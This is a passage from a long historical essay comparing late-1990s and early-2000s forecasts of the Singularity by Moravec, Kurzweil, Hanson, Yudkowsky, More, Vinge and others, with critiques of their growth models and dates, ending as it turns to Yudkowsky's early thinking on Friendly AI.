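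The highest of these is 100,000 times the lowest, yet the dates differ much less, because exponential growth covers large factors quickly. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that personal computers had just passed 100 MIPS in 1997, still a factor of a million, or 20 doublings, short of the brain. At one doubling a year, the rate he saw in the late 1990s, they would catch up in 2017. At the 1980s rate of one every 18 months, they would catch up in 2027, and at the earlier rate of one every two years, in 2037. A hundredfold error in the brain estimate amounts to fewer than seven doublings, so it moves the date by 7 to 13 years, less than the 20-year difference between the fastest and slowest doubling rates.

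### From hardware to intelligence

The calculation gives a date for hardware. To get from that to a date for AI, Moravec argued that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers' machines do. He said that AI stood still from 1960 to 1990 because its budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper, which left a typical program with about 1 MIPS throughout. After 1990 the available computing power doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

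Hanson replied that Moravec had picked his examples from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those fields needed faster computers. They had instead chosen problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew, which faster hardware would not change. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest, as his argument seemed to imply he should.

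In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model was incomplete without estimates of how many trials AI needs and how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the power of their machines. Moravec had no measured trend for discoveries comparable to the one he had for computing power.

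Kurzweil agreed that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and expected the software to come from copying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was also improving exponentially, and he thought that by about 2030 robots the size of blood cells would scan the brain from inside its capillaries. But a sharper scan shows only where the connections are, and somebody still has to work out what they do. Kurzweil had examples of that work, such as a computer model of part of the human hearing system, but no measured rate of progress.

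### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law is that an evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to create the next. His best evidence was a graph of how much computing $1,000 bought, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upward on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

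His explanation uses three quantities that change over time: V, the computing power that a dollar buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and N, total spending on computation. The simple version has two assumptions, with constants c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub>:

- V = c<sub>1</sub>W (better knowledge gives proportionally better computers)
- dW/dt = c<sub>2</sub>V (better computers add proportionally more knowledge each year)

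Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>W. Knowledge then follows ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time.

To get the upward curve, Kurzweil added spending:

- dW/dt = c<sub>2</sub>NV
- N = c<sub>3</sub>e<sup>c<sub>4</sub>t</sup> (spending grows exponentially)

The growth rate of knowledge is now c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>N, which rises exponentially along with N. The solution is W = W<sub>0</sub> exp[(c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>c<sub>3</sub>/c<sub>4</sub>) e<sup>c<sub>4</sub>t</sup>], a "double exponential". (The 2001 essay has a different formula, in which the exponent grows only as the square of time; the 2005 appendix corrects it.) Growth is therefore double-exponential, rather than exponential, only because expenditure grows. If N stays constant, so does the doubling time.

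Kurzweil fitted a curve of this type to the twentieth-century data. On this curve, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is 10 raised to the power (6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11). The table compares the dates he took from the curve with the dates that would follow if the doubling time stayed at about 1.2 years, as it was on the curve in 2000. "All human brains" means ten billion brains.

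| Milestone | Kurzweil's date | With a constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2028 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2037 | 2048 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2049 | 2068 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2059 | 2088 |

The second level of exponential growth hardly affects the first date but moves the last one almost thirty years earlier. Kurzweil's most dramatic claims therefore depend heavily on his explanation of the upward curve.

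That explanation does not fit his own numbers well. In the fitted curve, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century. The equations make the growth rate proportional to spending, so spending on computation should also have risen by a factor of only 3.4 during the twentieth century, or about 1.2 percent a year. World economic output grew about 37-fold in that time, and spending on computing went from almost nothing to about a trillion dollars a year. If progress were proportional to spending, computers would have sped up far more than they did. The most likely reason they didn't is that each improvement became harder to find and more expensive, which the equations leave out.

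### When computers design computers

The computers in Kurzweil's data were designed mostly by people. In "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky asked what would happen once AIs designed them. Suppose human-equivalent AIs take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the new computers, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes two years of their own time but only one calendar year. The one after that takes six months. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, after which computing power is infinite. Yudkowsky called this projection pessimistic because it assumed that only the speed of thought would improve, not its quality.

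In September 1998, on the Extropians email list, Hanson called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He had already described its weak point in his comment on Vinge: it assumes that improvements stay equally hard to make, but people usually make the easiest ones first. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable ideas early, so the returns to further schooling eventually fall. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder".

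If each doubling is r times as hard as the one before, and the designers work twice as fast after each doubling, then each doubling takes r/2 times as long as the last. In Yudkowsky's example, r = 1. If the first doubling takes two years, endless doublings take a total of 2/(1 − r/2) years, provided that r is below 2.

| r | Each step compared with the last | First ten doublings | All doublings |
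|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half as long | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | three-quarters as long | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 5 percent shorter | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | the same | 20 years | never finished |
| 2.5 | 25 percent longer | 67 years | never finished |

At r = 2 the feedback produces ordinary exponential growth, and above 2 progress slows down even though the designers keep getting faster. Positive feedback alone therefore doesn't imply an explosion. It is also hard to tell from the early steps which case applies. Four doublings take 7.4 years if r is 1.9 and 8 years if it is 2, but only the first path ever reaches infinity. Real machines would hit physical limits first, which is why Kurzweil, in his 2005 appendix, rejected formulas that reach infinity at a finite date.

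Hanson also tested the simple model against history. If the doubling time depends on all human thinking, hardware should have improved faster as the population grew. But the population had tripled since 1930, and doubling times had not shortened to match. If it depends only on hardware researchers' thinking, doubling the number of researchers next year should halve the doubling time, and Hanson did not expect it to. He doubted that even many people could have greatly sped up computer development in 1700.

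Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that "Recursive Moore's Law" was not a plausible scenario, since there was no reason to assume that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He thought actual progress would be faster, because the example left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence itself. Once technology can improve the minds that produce it, he argued, the record of human progress no longer applies.

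He was right that a record of human engineers cannot rule out an explosion among machines, but it cannot show that one will happen either. Without the calculation, he had no estimate of how strong the feedback would be. Damien Sullivan added that this feedback loop was already running, since engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. Sullivan accepted that computers would take over more of this work, but asked why that should make growth "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

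### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's own forecast also came from extrapolation, but he used the history of the whole economy. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he looked for the simplest description of estimated world economic output over two million years. He found that output had grown exponentially for long periods, each with its own doubling time, and that switches between these "growth modes" were rare. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

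| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

The figures for industry look odd because the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his preferred model, the modes overlap, and farming and industry helped each other so much that the transition from one to the other was slow and still under way. Growth would therefore keep accelerating until the economy doubled about every six years.

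If another mode follows and speeds up growth by as much as one of the earlier changes did, its doubling time would be 6.3 years divided by about 140, 150 or 250, which is between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson worked through an example in which the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. He admitted that this sounded fantastic, but thought forecasts of the earlier changes would have sounded just as fantastic to people living before them.

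The narrow range is misleading. Hanson also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, whose average error was 1.8 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the model he preferred. Under the simpler model, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which first announced the idea, gave a range of one month to four years. The two models fit the past almost equally well but give very different forecasts, and each forecast rests on three or four earlier changes.

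The timing is even less certain. One method of extrapolating from the past changes gives 1976, 1996 or 2072 for the arrival of the next mode. Another gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting growth over the next hundred years. World output rose by a factor of 37 in that period. The simpler model gave 35, but the preferred one gave only 22, mainly because it placed the change to industry about forty years too late. He concluded that the method was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

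World output has since grown more slowly than the preferred model's six-year doubling time implies. Hanson repeated that figure in a popular version, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reports that output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. This doesn't rule out a faster mode, but the forecast of a two-week doubling time started from the six-year figure.

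Hanson's approach suggests where to look for a new mode. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. If the industrial mode began with science, its growth rate was visible in a tiny part of the economy long before it spread to the rest. A future mode might likewise start as a small sector that grows at the new mode's rate and does not slow down as it gets bigger. Most fast-growing sectors do slow down. Computer hardware, the fastest example Hanson mentioned, was doubling every one to two years rather than every two weeks.

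### Peaks and S-curves

Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen who commented on Vinge's concept in 1998, thought forecasters tended to choose the wrong trends. They had looked first at population and then at energy use, and both had slowed down. They had next looked at expansion into space, but turned to computer memory and speed before it could slow down too. Chislenko suggested that people naturally pay most attention to whatever is just about to peak, when its growth is most impressive, and forget that they were recently just as excited about something else. He had once calculated with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

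Population growth is a good example. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fit well, but population growth slowed within decades. Chislenko's argument shows that an impressive curve is weak evidence that growth will last, because forecasters would have picked an impressive curve whether or not the growth was going to last. The argument does not show that computing was about to peak in 1998, and it did not peak then.

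Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts business trends, made the objection more precise. Modis (2011) argued in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every exponential curve describing real growth is the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off at a ceiling. Kurzweil often wrote of the "knee" of an exponential, where growth begins to look explosive. Modis placed the knee where an S-curve starts to fall below the exponential, at no more than about 13 percent of the ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concluded that the growing quantity can increase only about tenfold after the knee.

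The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. On a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, a quantity at 1 percent of its ceiling is only 1 percent below the matching exponential. At 10 percent, the exponential is 11 percent higher, and at the halfway point it is twice as high. With ordinary errors in the data, nobody can see the ceiling until growth is close to it. For the same reason, the curve cannot show that the ceiling is near. An exponential has no real knee, because the point where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the graph. Modis assumed what he needed to prove when he treated the apparent knee as the start of the slowdown.

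Modis also applied S-curves to change in general, by counting milestones in history. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, twenty years after an earlier forecast, he reported that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His S-curve put the next one at about 2033. The result depends on which milestones are counted, and someone who included the smartphone or modern AI would reach a different one. Kurzweil claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. His claim has the same weakness, because overall progress, unlike calculations per second, has no agreed unit.

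Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. But he thought another technology would then take over, because this had already happened at least four times, as computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next. Moravec made a similar argument about chips alone. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers gave detailed reasons why progress was about to stop, but it sped up. Research laboratories already had the solutions, and companies paid to develop them when the need arose.

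This is a good reply to the claim that growth must end when one technology reaches its limits, but it is weaker evidence that growth will continue. Four successful changes of technology make a fifth likely, but Kurzweil's later dates might depend on several more. Trends in other fields have changed abruptly. A commenter on *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the top speed of aircraft and spacecraft rose exponentially until people reached space and then stopped rising, while DNA sequencing suddenly began to improve several times faster. Computing is a famous example of exponential growth partly because its growth continued.

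The computer scientist Nick Szabo later argued that a chain of S-curves cannot stay exponential forever. Computation needs matter, and even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light can reach only a volume that grows with the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential. Kurzweil agreed that such limits exist but calculated that computing would not approach them for more than a century. Szabo's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that exponential growth had occurred in particular operations, such as arithmetic or typesetting, and he saw no such growth in intelligence in general. Chislenko had earlier made a similar point, that computers a million times more powerful would give people "a lot of very fast insects" if the mind of a small insect was all they could model.

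### What a trend can support

Extrapolation works best when forecasters project the same quantity they measured, over a period much shorter than the record, and the causes of the trend stay the same. A forecast that $1,000 would buy far more computing in 2010 than in 2000 met all three conditions. For longer forecasts, forecasters need a reason to prefer one curve to another, because many curves fit the same past. Hanson's data also fit a curve that went to infinity in 2004, though with an average error of 10 percent. In a later debate, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one contributor who had modelled this history mathematically thought the data were so poor that advanced mathematics might add little to informal argument.

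The arguments above require a causal theory at two points. The first is the step from hardware to intelligence, where Moravec needed to know how discoveries depend on computers and researchers. The second is when machines take over the research, because the people who produced the trend are no longer producing it. Yudkowsky's disagreement with Kurzweil, and Vinge's and More's views of the transition, largely concern what happens then.

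Hanson also tried a causal theory in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), which modelled growth as the result of supply and demand for investment. In the slow mode, people's impatience limits growth, since they would rather spend some of their wealth now than invest it. If technology makes investment profitable enough, they invest all they can, and only the amount of wealth in the world limits growth. Hanson still needed historical trends to estimate when the change would come, and he put it about a century and a half away, later than most of the dates from his growth modes. But in this model a rising return on investment causes the change, so people can track that return instead of waiting to see whether the date was right.

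## Rival accounts of what drives the Singularity (1998 to 2002)

Nobody could predict from a trend line what would happen once machines took over research from people, so the members of the group relied on their own ideas of what drives progress. Between 1998 and 2002 it became clear that people who all used the word "Singularity" expected quite different things.

### More's surge

Max More expected fast change without any break from the past. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's concept, he picked out two assumptions that he did not share:

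1. Once AI reaches the human level, superintelligence follows quickly and almost automatically.
2. Once superintelligence exists, everything changes within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

More noticed that he differed from most of Vinge's listeners, who doubted that anyone could build human-level AI. He was sure that somebody would, but doubted what was supposed to come next.

More disputed the first assumption, arguing that a human-level mind running very fast would still have a limited imagination, need the cooperation of slower minds and have to wait for experimental results. He noted that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists had not raised anyone to a higher level. He saw no reason why AIs should do better, and thought that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

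The comparison with cognitive scientists is fairly weak. A person cannot copy their own brain, change one part and run the copy to see what happens, but a programmer can do this with a program, and so could an AI. The point about experiments is stronger. If thinking takes up 90 percent of the time in a research project, and experiments, purchases and waiting for other people take up the rest, a mind that thinks a million times faster will finish the project only about ten times sooner. The size of the slow part must vary a lot, and More did not estimate it. It is large in medicine, where doctors may have to watch patients for years, and small for a program that rewrites its own code. Vinge also expected fast minds to replace many experiments with simulations. More's argument is therefore better evidence that the physical world would change slowly than that an AI would improve itself slowly.

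According to More, computer scientists accepted the second assumption more readily than economists did. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation to change anything, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. A few superintelligences would have little effect on the world economy, but millions working together would have a large one. More concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity."

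Others in the 1998 discussion supported him. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford wrote that a "simple resistive term" in the equations can make any singularity non-singular, and that the real world always has one. When Hal Finney suggested that laboratories might soon produce ideas faster than society could absorb them, Hanson replied that they had long done so.

More treated the number of superintelligences as a separate question from whether anyone can build one. If the first is a program, though, its owners can copy it onto more hardware, and a few could become millions as fast as computers get cheaper. His argument works better for the route he considered most likely, a closer integration of people with machines, since nobody can copy a person.

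### What might slow Kurzweil's curves

More and Kurzweil (2002) compared their views in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, published on Kurzweil's website in February of that year. More now described the surge as a phase change from human to posthuman life, extremely fast by historical standards but not instantaneous. He thought people could go through it in stages and would probably achieve very long lives before superintelligence. He would not give a single date, but he expected the change no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around mid-century.

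Kurzweil said that his own formulas implied at least a surge. He and More disagreed about what would slow it. More pointed out that steel mills, electricity and the telephone all took decades to have widespread effects. In his work with businesses, he had often seen good software fail because the company did not change its procedures or its employees' incentives. He expected different parts of technology and society to advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster". He had no way to model this, and guessed that it might delay the transition by two years or by twenty.

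Kurzweil accepted that the rates differ but denied that the slow parts hold back the fast ones. He said that farmers who still ploughed with oxen had not slowed down Intel, and that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the long-term trends. He compared obstacles such as the restrictions on stem cell research to stones in a river, which the water flows around.

The example of the oxen misses More's point, because those farmers have no part in making chips and so cannot delay them, whereas programmers help make AI. Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. At those rates, 24 years would improve price-performance about 17 million times but make programmers only about 16 times more productive. If AI needs both hardware and software, its date depends mainly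 on whichever improves more slowly. Kurzweil proposed to avoid this problem by getting the software from the brain, which he expected researchers to have reverse-engineered by 2029. He said they already had satisfactory models of at least two dozen of its several hundred regions.

Near the end, Kurzweil said he expected the Singularity around 2045, perhaps only five years from More's best guess. The two men agreed less than these dates suggest, because they would have drawn different conclusions from the same events. If someone built a human-level AI in 2029 and companies then took thirty years to make good use of it, that would support More's account and count against Kurzweil's.

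Kurzweil also reported emails he had exchanged with Moravec in 1999 about whether progress would lead to a "wall" or a surge. In Kurzweil's own equations, computing power was proportional to knowledge, which gives a surge. Moravec objected that innovations multiply each other's effects. A better algorithm and a better circuit, each of which doubles the speed, together make a computer four times as fast. Even if power grows only as the square of knowledge, the equations reach infinity at a finite date, which is the wall. Kurzweil concluded that the difference between a wall and a surge came from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". He chose the surge because he found the alternative hard to imagine, so his choice did not rest on his data.

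More worried about how the idea affected its believers. He thought people who saw the Singularity as inevitable, and as other people's work, might treat it as a promise of salvation and stop taking responsibility for the future. He called them "Passive Singularitarians", and complained about advocates of longer life who did not exercise or eat well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. He thought Vinge's phrase about throwing away all the previous rules "in the blink of an eye" came dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture". More considered a posthuman future highly likely but thought it would still take hard work, some wisdom and luck. Kurzweil said he shared More's dislike of passivity, because technology could go badly wrong on the way.

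### Vinge and Kurzweil take questions

Four months later, in *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, Vinge and Kurzweil (2002) answered questions on SCIFI.COM for about an hour, with Gardner Dozois, the editor of *Asimov's Science Fiction*, as host. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 there would be "strong AI", able to pass the Turing test by conversing as well as a person, and that it would soar past human intelligence because machines can share what they know. "But that's not the Singularity", he added. Strong AI was only the means by which technology would keep growing exponentially. The Singularity itself, when technology would "appear to tear the fabric of human understanding", would come in the mid-2040s.

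Vinge saw the arrival of superhuman intelligence as the decisive event and thought the second and third generations of machines might follow within weeks. Kurzweil expected a gap of about sixteen years. Neither man remarked on this difference, and they agreed on most other things.

Yudkowsky was in the audience and asked Kurzweil how he reconciled the two dates. Kurzweil replied that a machine passing the Turing test would not immediately change history. People would have to create many more such machines, the machines would have to evolve into true superintelligences, and nanotechnology would have to mature, which would "take a bit longer". This answer is closer to More's 1998 view than to Vinge's.

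A programmer asked how to help with research leading to the Singularity. Kurzweil listed fields such as molecular computing and brain research, and said that no single project existed because the Singularity would result from thousands of smaller advances. Yudkowsky then asked what the two guests would say if the first team to build a self-improving AI were in the chatroom. Kurzweil doubted that there would be such a clear threshold, but answered "Respect your elders". Vinge found it hard to think of surefire safety advice, but bet that arms races against time were most likely to lead to "hellish disasters".

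### Yudkowsky's charge against Kurzweil

On the SL4 list, Ben Goertzel gave Kurzweil credit for helping people understand the Singularity and suggested that he probably hoped to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, replied on 15 June that Kurzweil was describing something else under the same name. He made three claims about Kurzweil's model:

- **AI does not change the pace of progress.** The "Grinding Gears of Industry" produce AI, then superhuman AI, then uploads, and go on turning as before. Kurzweil's timeline runs from one brain's worth of computing for $1,000 to a thousand brains' worth a decade later, as though the new minds made no difference to the work.
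- **Individuals cannot affect the result.** To say that some action would improve the chances is to admit that things might go wrong without it, and Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil saw any such admission as a weakness in his argument.
- **Copying the brain is the only way to build AI.** Kurzweil would never grant that a general understanding of intelligence might get there sooner.

Yudkowsky cited two of Kurzweil's remarks as evidence for the first claim. One was the pair of dates Kurzweil gave in the chat. The other came from a recent meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, where Yudkowsky had asked why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. He remembered Kurzweil answering, "Well, that's another reason to expect Moore's Law to remain on course."

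Yudkowsky misquoted the chat when he said Kurzweil put the tear in human understanding at 2040. That year came from Yudkowsky's own question, and Kurzweil had said the mid-2040s. The correct date suits Yudkowsky's case better, since it makes the puzzling gap after 2029 longer. The only source for the other remark is Yudkowsky's memory.

The first claim is half right. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, and wrote that "One year would be like a millennium." They would begin by making themselves more intelligent still. Kurzweil therefore did expect superhuman minds to speed up progress. But he also wrote in the essay that the pace of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings make a factor of about a thousand, so if the trend continued, a year would be like a millennium by about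 2100 anyway. Kurzweil did not say when his scientists would be at work, but he did not describe them pushing progress above the trend, which continues because of their work. His curve for computing power likewise passes through 2029 without a jump.

Kurzweil's reason, which Damien Sullivan had also raised in 1998, was that computers already helped to design computers. In a talk published by the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil said that engineers now chose some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. On this view, the trend already includes the machines' help. This makes sense of Kurzweil's remark about Moore's law, since the trend can continue only if the designers keep getting better.

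But steady progress under partial automation does not show that progress will stay steady once automation is complete. If computers already do most of the work, the people who do the rest limit the pace, just as slow experiments would limit More's fast thinkers. Replacing those people with minds that work a million times faster would remove that bottleneck. Whether progress then jumps depends on the next bottleneck, which neither Kurzweil nor Yudkowsky had measured.

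Kurzweil's own writing contradicts much of the second claim. In 2000 he had argued for ethical guidelines, regulation and defences against dangerous technologies, and had written that the story of the century "has not yet been written". He thought that people could influence how safely technology develops. Yudkowsky was more accurate about timing. Kurzweil told More that halting progress was essentially impossible, and he gave the programmer in the chat no particular task. Kurzweil explained that he had begun studying trends because most inventors fail through bad timing and he wanted to "catch the wave at the right time", an aim that takes the wave's timing as given.

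The third claim is wrong. More and Kurzweil had discussed this point in February, when Kurzweil said he did not consider reverse engineering the brain the only way to achieve strong AI. He relied on it as proof that at least one workable path existed. Yudkowsky's post portrays Kurzweil as avoiding this argument because it was "too complex for Kurzweil to explain on television".

Yudkowsky conceded that Kurzweil's work was probably a net benefit, because people who heard of the Singularity from Kurzweil might look it up and find the Singularity Institute. He called Kurzweil "a man with an idea" and his own circle "people with a cause".

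### Target dates and forecasts

Yudkowsky thought that the builders of AI would largely decide when the Singularity came. His dates were therefore often targets, dates that he aimed to meet, rather than forecasts of when something would probably happen. In a post of June 1999, Yudkowsky put the difference this way: "the futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals". (A Singularitarian, in his usage, was someone working to bring the Singularity about.)

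In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) called his schedule "an interventionist timeline". Its target of 2010, or preferably 2005, was his estimate of the deadline for beating more destructive technologies, and was "not the most likely date". He was most concerned about nanotechnology, which he thought could wipe out humanity in a war. The plan centred on a seed AI, a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again.

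Yudkowsky did not think that one team could afford to write the seed AI from scratch. He planned for volunteers to write its core as open-source software, which anyone may read and improve. Companies would adopt early versions as programming tools, because even a modest cut in programming costs would be worth a great deal to them, and their investment would improve the AI further. A nonprofit institute would pay for the first prototype and the final project. Within months of founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he had dropped most of this plan. He now believed that a small private team could build the seed AI, so starting an industry might be unnecessary.

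In September 1998, he had told the Extropians list that he thought he could have an AI with more than human scientific ability running within five years, given a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project and as much computing power as a human brain has. With much less computing power, it might take ten years. He expected the Singularity to follow between one hour and one year later.

By January 2001 Yudkowsky had moved his dates earlier, and members of the list asked why. He said he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers, and had cut his estimate of the computing power it needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Neurons are so slow, he argued, that the brain needs huge numbers of them working in parallel to do what a fast processor can do in sequence. Samantha Atkins, a list member, asked for the project plan, the funding and the evidence: "Where is the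 beef?" Yudkowsky answered that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down.

This exchange shows how differently Yudkowsky and Kurzweil reasoned about dates. Yudkowsky moved his because of an idea about design that nobody else could inspect. Kurzweil would have wanted data before changing his estimate of the computing required by a factor of 10,000, and even that change would have moved his dates by only about thirteen years, or thirteen doublings at his rate of one a year.

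Yudkowsky also made ordinary forecasts. In January 2002, he gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. The writer Kevin Kelly later wrote that he had predicted 2005, but that year was only the early end of his range and, separately, a target.

A missed forecast counts against the forecaster's model of the world, while a missed target may only mean that the money never came. Yudkowsky once said that he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the Singularity in 2005 if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. Nobody did, so the claim was never tested. But a target still implies a prediction. Someone who aims for 2005 must think that 2005 is possible, and Yudkowsky's 1998 promise of five years was a strong claim about how hard the problem is.

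The underlying disagreement was about where progress in AI comes from. In 1998, Hanson contrasted Yudkowsky's expectation of "a few big wins" with his own view that AI needs a great many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to collect. If Hanson is right, thousands of people contribute, no single team has much effect on when AI arrives, and a trend is a sensible guide. If progress depends mostly on a few ideas, whoever has them first can beat the trend by decades. Kurzweil's evidence that computing kept improving through wars and depressions supports Hanson's view for hardware, but it has little bearing on AI software, for which nobody had a comparable record.

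### Joy and Lanier

Two critics from outside the group reached large audiences in 2000. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned readers of *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened humanity. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, dated his unease to the day he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He took the forecasts seriously and concluded that researchers should give up the most dangerous fields.

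Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, defended Joy against those who thought such technologies were a century away. But he argued that nobody could give up a field like nanotechnology, because it results from making things smaller in every branch of technology, and that a ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would agree, for example, not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. More went further in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, calling relinquishment "a utopian fantasy". He argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though those are relatively easy to detect.

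More presented the nuclear example as more one-sided than it is. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not, so restraint can limit a technology without stopping it. Yudkowsky also feared nanotechnology, but he wanted to build AI faster so that it would arrive first. He and Joy agreed that people could change what happens, but disagreed about whether to speed up AI or restrain it.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the underlying belief that machines could think in "One Half a Manifesto". In "One Half an Argument", Kurzweil replied that Lanier simply assumed that a computer could not be as subtle as the brain. Computers could already emulate a neuron, or even a substantial cluster of neurons, in detail, and he asked where between the cluster and the whole brain Lanier thought this would stop working. The challenge is fair, although success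 with a cluster does not guarantee success with the whole brain. If Lanier was right, Yudkowsky's account failed completely and Kurzweil's lost its central step, but Vinge and More could still rely on making people more intelligent.

### The five accounts compared

The table gives each writer's position from 1998 to 2002. The speed given for Hanson comes from his growth modes, under which the whole economy might one day double within weeks.

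| | Main driver | Route to superintelligence | Speed | How much people can know | What individuals can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kurzweil** | Each generation of technology helps to build the next | Mainly copying the brain, then merging people with machines | Human-level AI by 2029, Singularity about 2045, with no break in the trend | A good deal, including dates | How safely technology develops, but hardly when |
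| **Vinge** | Faster hardware, then the superhuman minds it makes possible | AI, networks, amplified people or biology | Possibly weeks, possibly decades | The approach, but little about the aftermath | Perhaps the outcome, by avoiding arms races |
| **More** | Human effort and technology, at the pace institutions allow | Mainly people integrated with machines | A surge over years or decades, around mid-century | General trends rather than dates | A good deal, since success is likely but not inevitable |
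| **Hanson** | Growth of the whole economy through many small innovations | Many kinds of mind, including uploads | Possibly very fast growth, but spread across the economy | Much of it, using existing sciences | Little, if no single insight matters much |
| **Yudkowsky** | Intelligence that improves itself | A seed AI written by a small team | An hour to a year after AI surpasses human scientists | How to get there, but not what follows | The date, and whether AI arrives before nanotechnological war |

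## Can builders know what their AI will bring about? (2001 to 2006)

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought he knew how to build a superintelligence but not what it would do, and this did not worry him much. He expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to replace the arbitrary goals its designers gave it with better ones. By the end of 2002 he believed instead that a superintelligence would pursue whatever goals its design gave it, and that his own early design would have killed everyone. From then on he held that builders must know the outcome before they switch the machine on. Others on the SL4 list doubted that this was possible, or thought the outcome depended on something other than the design.

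### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, one of a series of essays on the change, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled giving up his old view in stages. In 2001 he treated Friendly AI, his new term for AI designed to be reliably good for people, as a precaution. He reasoned that someone choosing between a design known to be safe and one that might not be should build the safe one. But he was not yet sure that a superintelligence could devote itself to something as pointless as making paperclips. He also still used the human mind as his starting point. When a reader named Emil Gilliam suggested that his AI looked a lot like his account of human thought, Yudkowsky replied that engineers probably could not build a completely alien mind, since they would not understand it while building it.

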